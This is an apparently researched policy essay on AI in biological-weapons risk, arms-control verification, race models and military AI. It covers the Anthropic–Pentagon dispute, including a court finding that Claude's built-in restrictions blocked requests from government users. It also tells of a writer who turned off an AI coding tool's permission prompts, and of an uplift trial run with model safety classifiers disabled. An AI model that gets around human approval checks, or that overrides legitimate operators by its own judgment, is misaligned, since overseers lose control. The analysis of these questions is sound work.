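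As a safeguard, many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. Someone could tamper with the software and databases used for this screening, or evade them. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed some harmful proteins after AI had redesigned them. They worked with the software's developers on an update that closed most but not all of the gap.

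### How much do language models help?

Uplift is the ability AI gives people beyond what they could do without it. The best test of it in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

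The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They arranged for the models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to be turned off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks.

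| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people finished the central tasks that the estimate in the first row is very uncertain. It is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from these models is unlikely, but a modest one is more likely than none. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps, though both groups rated YouTube as the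 most helpful resource.

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and their successors are much more capable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of such weapons, and Google described one user who tried to write a guide, according to NTI.

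One of Anthropic's cases shows how hard it is to judge intent. A user asked Claude about research that was explicitly meant to weaken a microbe, a common step in vaccine development, but that could also contribute to a weapon. Claude supplied the information. Anthropic could read the conversation, and it considered the user's country, the institution's credibility and whether the user had tried to hide their identity. A foreign intelligence service usually has far less information when it judges the intent behind another state's research.

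None of this evidence measures what a state could gain from AI. The trial tested beginners working alone for eight weeks. A state can employ experienced virologists for years, so it has little need for a chatbot that teaches basic laboratory skills. It would probably benefit more from design tools used by experts, which the trial did not test. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers is more relevant to states, but the company was rating its own model and cannot compare a secret laboratory's work with and without AI.

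Faster design might also matter less than it seems. If design took one year of a five-year project and AI cut it to a month, the project would still take just over four years. But an outsider does not know how long each stage takes in a rival's laboratory, or whether the laboratory exists. As with drone software, a cautious planner may prepare for far more than the rival can do.

### From suspicion to rivalry

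The major powers already accuse each other of breaking the ban. In 2024, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes and raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was running military biological laboratories there and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, and the proposal failed. CBW Events reports that Russia was still pressing a proposal about military laboratories abroad at the Convention's talks in August 2026.

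Most of these disputes are older than the current AI models, and AI did not cause them. It plays a larger part in the competition over biotechnology. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, created by the US Congress, warned that China was moving quickly towards dominance in the field and that the United States had about three years to respond. The commission called for at least $15 billion of government spending over five years. Much of its concern was about medicines, jobs and supply chains, but it presented biotechnology as a matter of national security.

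Both governments have since tightened limits on data and suppliers. An American rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of large sets of Americans' genetic data to China and Russia. In December 2025, Congress moved to stop federal agencies from buying from biotechnology companies that the government lists as security concerns. China has long controlled exports of its citizens' genetic material and data, and in March 2025 it barred the American company Illumina from selling gene-sequencing machines to China.

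The restriction with the clearest link to AI is a less famous one from January 2025, when the US Commerce Department limited exports of some advanced laboratory instruments. The department's reasons included the risk that data from these instruments could help train biological design tools. China's ban on Illumina, by contrast, came just as new American tariffs took effect and looks more like part of the trade war. Whatever their motive, these restrictions make rivalry worse because scientists who no longer share data or equipment know less about each other's work.

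### Weak weapons and a common enemy

There are good reasons to doubt that states will race to build biological weapons. NTI points out that these weapons could be devastating and cheap to produce, but are slower and less predictable than other weapons. An army trying to stop an advancing column has little use for a disease that takes days to cause illness and might infect its own side. Better design tools could remove some of these drawbacks, but an infection would still not be as fast and predictable as a missile. Biological weapons have also spread far less over the past half-century than many people feared, and CBW Events gives the Convention, despite its weaknesses, much of the credit.

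Both powers also have reason to fear terrorists, criminals or lone individuals who might start an outbreak that crosses borders. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, China's ambassador Shen (2025) told a UN committee that eliminating the threat of biological and chemical weapons was a common interest of all humankind. The United States (2025) told the same committee that it was concerned about countries and non-state actors pursuing biological weapons.

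In biology, each state benefits directly from the other's precautions. Suppose a terrorist group could order what it needs from suppliers in the United States or China, and screening in each country independently stops 90% of such attempts. A group that tried both countries would get through in at least one of them 19% of the time. If the United States raised its rate to 99% and China did nothing, the group would still succeed about 11% of the time. Most of the remaining risk to Americans would then come from Chinese suppliers, so helping China improve its screening would be in the United States' own interest.

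The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss this danger. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the two countries would define protocols for threats including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him mentioning non-state actors but not biology, so it is unclear how prominent biological weapons will be in the talks.

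Cooperation between rivals is harder because a government that warns another about a dangerous capability may have to reveal what its own models can do. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump said after his summit with Xi that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was ahead. At the UN Security Council that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, while the American representative opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

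### Can AI check compliance?

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a meaningful opportunity in this, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) is much less hopeful. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the Convention's meetings that December.

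American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested AI could help states fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The other speakers hardly mentioned it, according to The Trench. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) found many aspects of the proposal unresolved but described DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political attention.

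The tasks on DiNanno's list are useful, and some are probably within reach. Finding a hidden weapons programme is much harder, because such programmes are rare and innocent research looks similar. If 5 of 10,000 monitored laboratories hide weapons work, a system that catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 4 guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones. Somebody would have to visit them all, and the Convention has no inspectors. A state whose laboratories were flagged could also claim that whoever built the software had rigged it.

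Progress on inspections depends on a working group that members set up in 2022 to strengthen the Convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In December 2025 it had agreed on about half of the text of its report and failed to finish the rest, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). The annual meeting that followed opened and closed on the same day because Russia objected to the procedure.

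By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally. All of it is provisional until they adopt the whole document, and they had put off some of the hardest subjects. Russia and Iran had raised objections in several sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, less than a year after Trump's speech. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists that China supports, CBW Events reports.

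Even if the working group fully succeeded, it would not create a verification system. The December 2025 draft proposed another working group to develop measures for checking compliance and consider whether to make any of them binding. The current group had one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

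## Why would an armed force restrain its own use of AI without an agreement?

Even without a treaty or inspectors, an armed force may hold back a new AI system, or limit what the system can do, because the force expects careless use to leave it worse off. Horowitz has argued this at length, mostly about nuclear weapons, where a mistake could destroy the country that made it. Whether the same reasoning applies to ordinary targeting software depends on who gets hurt when the software fails.

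### What a careless force has to lose

Horowitz's point that armed forces want systems that work applies most directly to the people who use them. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Horowitz says commanders and operators are "strongly incentivized to get it right" because their lives may depend on the system. He sees some evidence of this in the American armed forces, where fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems has been a key obstacle to adopting it.

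Armed forces also want secure computers, yet they still run networks with well-known weaknesses. Horowitz argues that the cases differ because such a network works well until somebody hacks it, while an algorithm trained on poor data can fail without an enemy's involvement. A force is therefore more likely to discover the algorithm's faults itself, at least if it tests the algorithm under the conditions that expose them.

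Commanders also want to keep control of their weapons, especially those that can kill many people. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships, has been able to choose its own targets since the 1980s, but an operator can leave that mode off until too many missiles are approaching at once. But convenience can weaken this preference. Schneider describes using an AI programming tool that kept asking for his permission. He approved so many requests that he looked up how to turn them off, and he says it has been fine so far.

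An armed force also has reason to be careful with AI because it could hit its own troops. Patriot missiles accidentally killed airmen on their own side in 2003, and Schneider imagines a drone that turns around and blows up the base it came from. A force that causes such an accident loses people and equipment, and probably the trust of the soldiers who have to work beside the machine.

An accident could also provoke retaliation. The force could say it never meant to attack, but Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident. An enemy that doesn't believe the explanation may hit back as hard as if the attack had been deliberate.

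Finally, a force that looks reckless can lose support. Allies can close their bases to it or stop sharing intelligence, and voters can turn against the war. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026), published by an American military studies centre, describes the moral foundation of command as a strategic asset and a "force multiplier". Filler argues this mainly from principle, so it is hard to say how much support a force would lose.

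The self-interest argument predicts that forces will use the AI they have good reason to trust and hold back the rest, not that they will use as little AI as possible. Filler points out that a commander who rejects a more precise AI tool in favour of a familiar but less accurate method may cause avoidable deaths. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes.

### Who pays for an accident?

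An armed force's choice can change when much of the harm falls on others. Suppose a force can field a targeting system now or keep testing it until it is safe. Fielding it early is worth 10 to the force but brings a 10% chance of an accident that does 300 worth of harm. The expected harm is 30, so the world is better off if the force waits.

If the force bears only 20% of the total expected harm of 30, it expects to lose 6 and gain 10, so it fields the system. It holds back only if it bears more than a third of the harm, because its expected loss is then greater than 10.

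If a rival fields a similar system, being without one becomes more dangerous, and the value of early fielding rises from 10 to 25. The force then prefers to wait only if it would bear more than 83% of the harm. If the rival reasons in the same way, both systems go into service and the chance of at least one accident rises to 19%.

| Share of the harm the force bears | Its expected loss | If the rival waits | If the rival fields |
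|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | fields | fields |
| 20% | 6 | fields | fields |
| 50% | 15 | waits | fields |
| 90% | 27 | waits | waits |

An accident that kills the force's own soldiers belongs near the bottom of the table, while one that kills civilians in a poor country without powerful allies belongs near the top, even if the software and the odds of an accident are the same. Self-interest should therefore make a force much more careful about distinguishing its own aircraft from the enemy's than about distinguishing civilians from combatants.

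The USS Vincennes case gives a rough idea of the share a powerful state may bear. In 1996, eight years after the ship shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board, or about $250,000 for each victim. The incident also did some damage to its reputation, but Iran had little power to impose a greater penalty.

Some models leave out harm to others. *To regulate or not* (2019) models competing AI developers and assumes that those who ignore safety may suffer a disaster that harms only them. A force in that position would bear the full expected harm of 30 and would wait even if its rival did not. This assumption makes the case for self-interest strongest, but it fits a submarine that might sink with its crew better than a system that selects targets in a city.

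A defender of self-interest can reply that the share isn't fixed. Journalists can expose an accident, allies can threaten to leave a coalition and victims can go to court, all of which give a force more reason to be careful. This is a good reply, but it partly concedes that restraint depends on norms, because allies and journalists punish what they consider improper. If nobody agrees on how much testing a targeting system needs, a force that skips the tests risks little damage to its reputation. The law of war provides part of a common standard by forbidding attacks on civilians, but it doesn't specify how reliable an algorithm has to be.

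Even a force that would suffer all the harm caused by its own haste might go too fast in order to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two motives in a model of three AI companies. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates and also wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. In the main example, the companies race through a dangerous stage of development in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

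Taking away the prize closes more than 90% of that gap, even though each company still ignores most of the harm to others. The result depends on the order of the steps, and when Gan averages over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%. He takes his main inputs from a scenario and does not present them as estimates. But if armed forces are at all similar, making them pay for their accidents would solve only part of the problem. In the invented example, too, the rival's decision to field was the biggest reason the required share was out of reach. Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down.

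### A race in which the leader sets the level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such races. The model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but according to the paper it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

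A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. With an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that every team can see how skilled the others are. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6.

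The next table shows the overall probability of a disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when skill ranges from 0 to 2. In this case, the most skilled team can be ahead by up to twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| | Teams know nobody's skill, not even their own | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
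| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more enmity and more competitors make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues did not expect that knowing more about the teams' skill would too. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting corners would change the result, whereas a team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' skill cannot tell whether it would.

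People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in this model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round, so their choices did not depend only on how much they liked taking risks. But they were playing a game, and an officer who might be killed by the unsafe option could well choose differently.

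### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and finds more room for restraint. It is a preprint about superintelligence and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

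Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Four variables decide what is best for them:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control is measured against the value of a safe win, so a cost of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
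- Uncertainty is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. The more of it there is, the less a state can rely on a lead, or on extra speed, to win.

A state that pauses causes no catastrophe if it still finishes first. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. The figure is a judgement about what experts believe, not a measured accident rate.

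Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty, and winning is worth 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but it risks losing control of the AI. If the harm from losing control equals the value of winning, racing is worth 0.57, so the state races. If the harm is twice as large, racing is worth only 0.45, so the state prefers to pause as long as the other does.

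According to the paper's formulas, when the cost is below about 1.6, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, which the paper calls "Preemption". Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in an assurance game, called "Trust", and each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls "Safe Harmony".

The fourth outcome, "Subversion", arises when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the harm from lost control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The trailing state races because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning.

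Restraint becomes easier if the loser has less to fear or if speed is a less reliable way to win. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between two equal states becomes stable at a cost of only 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect.

States act on the harm they expect from using AI. Roussel and colleagues think concern about that harm is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, and the AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order, both in 2023. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so governments have not moved steadily in one direction.

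### What carries over to armed forces

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the Armstrong model can describe disasters of a more general kind. The model's clearest lesson, that a state well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful, probably does hold for armed forces. Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) illustrates how much time with a hypothetical scenario. A rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because the rival makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. A leader with that much time could finish a long series of tests without any agreement, if it knew it was ahead.

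In Gan's model, careful domestic rules can also raise the total risk of catastrophe. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader safer, but the delay lets a racing rival catch up at a dangerous stage. Whether that could happen with military AI depends on how dangerous the rival's systems are. A slower but more reliable American targeting system would not make a Chinese one more likely to fail.

The assumption that a disaster ruins everyone does not hold for most military AI. It is plausible for software that could launch nuclear weapons, so self-interest offers the best hope of restraint there. But a targeting system that mistakes a wedding for a convoy does not threaten the state that built it. Suppose the harm from lost control were five times the value of winning, but each state bore only a fifth of it. Each would act as if the harm merely equaled the value of winning. In the model of Roussel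 and colleagues, two equal states would then race, whereas they could pause together if each bore the full harm.

Military AI development also has no fixed end point. Armed forces will update their software for decades, and a force that fields a system a year late can usually catch up. The winner's advantage is therefore smaller than in a race to superintelligence, which should make waiting easier, except in a war that could end before testing is finished. Both models also cover only a single contest, so they leave out the reciprocity that can sustain restraint between states that expect to meet again.

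### Wanting a reliable system and having one

A risk can deter a force only if the force recognizes it. In the invented example, a force that bears half of the harm expects to lose 15 and waits if its rival does too. If it mistakenly believes that the chance of an accident is 5% instead of 10%, it expects to lose only 7.5 and fields the system.

Some military software is very hard to test. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The software would have had to tell missiles from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance and the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Parnas concluded that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use.

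He thought some military software could work. Software became reliable because people used it, found the faults and corrected them. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to repair their programs, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. But a missile defence system would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

Horowitz's answer to overconfidence is better training, testing and experience. This is convincing for a drone that flies every day against a real enemy, but less so for systems that an armed force keeps for a major war. Lindsay points out that AI needs plenty of data and practice, while wars are rare and unpredictable. A force could want such a system to work, test it for years and still not find out whether it does until it is fighting a major war.

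### Accidents that nobody hears about

Retaliation and lost support can restrain a force only if others find out what it did. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this risk among competing developers. Those who ignore safety work faster, but in each round they have some chance of being caught and earning nothing. If ignoring safety raises a developer's earnings from 10 to 15 when it isn't caught, doing so raises its average earnings only if the chance of being caught is below one third.

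Armed forces can hide their mistakes more easily than companies can, because they can classify the report and close the area where the accident happened. Suppose a force bears 40% of the harm from an accident that becomes public, but only 15% if it stays secret. If half of all accidents stay secret, the force bears 27.5% on average, which is no longer enough to make it wait in the invented example. Rendall and colleagues, writing about superintelligence, expect racing itself to encourage secrecy.

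An armed force usually knows about its own accidents, even when the public does not, and still wants to repair the fault. Secrecy therefore weakens the reasons to make weapons reliable less than it weakens the reasons to protect civilians. But other forces cannot learn from an accident they never hear about, and may repeat it. Horowitz explains that a force might still keep an accident secret because disclosure might help an opponent make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective.

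Theorists disagree about whether secrecy about capabilities, as distinct from accidents, makes the race safer. It does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who studied two firms that share a risk of disaster, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. In Gan's own model of two countries, mutual restraint lasts only while each has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. That time shrinks as computing power grows. At the start of a pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it could do so in less than six. A government that isn't sure it would notice a secret advance in time has a reason to stop holding back before its rival does.

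### Whose self-interest?

Officials make a state's decisions, and what is good for an official's career may be bad for the country. Horowitz concedes to Schneider that the training, procedures and incentives that keep soldiers careful "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders", and he worries most about leaders who know little about AI and trust it too much.

Filler describes a strict tradition of responsibility in the US Navy, where a captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened. But he fears AI will act as a "moral car wash", letting senior leaders claim they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent a mistake, so that the blame falls on those below them. The tradition has also been stricter about damage to the Navy's own ships than about harm to outsiders. The captain of the Vincennes kept his command after his crew shot down the airliner,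 and later received a medal for his service in that post.

Time in office also matters. If a 10% risk of an accident is spread evenly over ten years, an official who leaves after two faces only a 2% chance of an accident while in office, but gets credit for fielding the system immediately. Roussel and colleagues raise the same problem for governments, since an American administration has to think about elections every few years and may neglect the country's long-term interest.

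These incentives can also make officials too cautious. An officer who would take the blame for an accident but not for a delay may hold back a system that would have saved lives. Horowitz expects conflict between armed forces that are reluctant to adopt unproven technology and governments that want it quickly. The outcome will depend partly on what superiors reward. They would learn of a delay within weeks from the monthly reports that Hegseth ordered, but a rare fault might not show up for years.

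## How have armed forces used AI in the absence of rules made for it?

If self-interest makes armed forces careful, we should see that care in wars they have fought without any agreement on AI, and it should last when the fighting gets hard. We should also expect them to take more care over whether their systems work than over whom they hurt, because an attacker bears little of the harm done to civilians.

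| | Reliability | Human control | Protection of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests still required, with fewer people to oversee them | Humans decide on strikes, by the military's own account | Weaker since 2025 |
| Israel in Gaza | Army accepted a 10% error rate, by anonymous accounts | Formal approval, sometimes in about 20 seconds, by anonymous accounts | Poor |
| Ukraine | Improving through use | Operators usually choose the target | Little evidence about AI's effect |
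| Russia | Largely unknown | Possibly none on some drones, by Ukrainian accounts | Poor, even with human pilots |
| China | Doubted by its own specialists | Strong in principle | Untested |

These scores are rough because much of the evidence comes from the armed forces themselves, their enemies or anonymous sources.

### American limits and what became of them

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the weapons enter service, and they look for evidence from realistic tests. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept these core requirements.

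The directive bans no weapon and does not require a human to approve each shot. Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 revision, told Schneider that it governs how the department develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance, tied to the law of war, covers the decision to use force with any weapon. He gave the example of radar-seeking missiles, in service since the 1980s. After launch, the missile finds and destroys a radar by itself, even one on the roof of a hospital, but the pilot remains responsible for firing it.

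The directive is good evidence for the self-interest argument. No treaty required it, and Human Rights Watch had published its first call for a ban on such weapons only two days earlier, too late to have prompted it. Its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when officials are most tempted to skip it. The department also doesn't publish its review results, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever blocked a weapon from going ahead.

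In February 2020 the department also adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off. The department adopted the principles partly because it needed engineers who were willing to work with it. In 2018, Google employees had protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google had let the contract lapse. Adopting the principles served the department's self-interest only because the engineers had their own views about proper conduct.

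The directive was still in force when Horowitz spoke to Schneider in 2026, but it is only a departmental policy, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may waive it. Congress has required only that the department report changes to the directive.

Cuts have affected the people who put such limits into practice more than the written limits themselves. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to about 45, calling many of its functions redundant. The services still run their own tests, but Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust them to judge their own weapons. Hegseth had already dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. In 2025 his department also moved to close the programme his predecessor set up to reduce civilian deaths. According to press reports quoting former officials, most of its staff of about 200 had gone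 by early 2026.

Schneider objected to Horowitz that legal limits are of little use if leaders ignore them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to deal with the Pentagon at all, and is not specific to autonomous weapons. He is right, but his reply also means that restraint in the use of AI depends on the same lawyers and investigators as restraint with any other weapon. A new government with different priorities made these cuts before the war on Iran, so battlefield pressure did not cause them.

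### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A major dispute over military AI in 2026 concerned limits set by a supplier, Anthropic. American agencies have used its language model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon began using it that year in connection with military operations, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

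Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see what the department did with the model, according to the facts set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

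Anthropic based its position on weapons mainly on reliability. It called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical too. But it considered today's models "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the department had not taken up its offer of joint research to improve reliability. It based its position on surveillance on principle. It argued that AI could assemble scattered, harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that existing law was not written with this in mind.

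Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use a Korean War-era law to compel it to provide its services. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

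Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label about an hour later and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked over two exceptions to the lawful use of Claude.

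Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be depending on a "black box" run by a hostile party. He also said that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, attacked the department in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active fighting.

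Michael later explained two of these charges in court papers. He said the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The questioning was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software supplier. Before the department imposed the label, Amodei had told it that his company did not object to the use in question.

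Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. Anthropic doubted that Claude could be trusted to choose targets, and the department doubted that it could rely on a model whose maker reserved the right to refuse. The department's worry has some merit. A commander who needs a company's permission during a battle does not fully control his forces, and voters can't remove the company's chief executive as they can a president. But this argument leaves the elected government as the only judge of its own restraint.

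It is doubtful that much was at stake for autonomous weapons. Horowitz thinks Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models. But as far as he knows, the Pentagon was not trying to put them in autonomous weapons, and he finds it hard to imagine a weapon that used one passing the department's review. He also thinks it matters whether a model runs in a data centre or on the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon usually has no data link, so a model that works only through the cloud cannot steer one, though it can still help plan an attack.

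The dispute is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants reckless weapons, and much better evidence that it will not let a supplier set limits, even on things it may have had no plans to do. Restraint by one company is also easy to get around, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, including a "safety layer" that Amodei, who was criticising a rival, dismissed in a leaked internal memo as "safety theater". A supplier that holds back alone is in much the same position as a state that holds back alone in the prisoner's dilemma.

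American politicians also took sides in the dispute. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, defended the company's two limits as "commonsense policies" with broad public support.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. It was undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and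 the department tests it first. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a 2018 supply chain law. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, and contrasted one company's financial losses with judicial interference in the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing what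 government users asked, and considered it the job of the president and the secretary of war to balance the risks.

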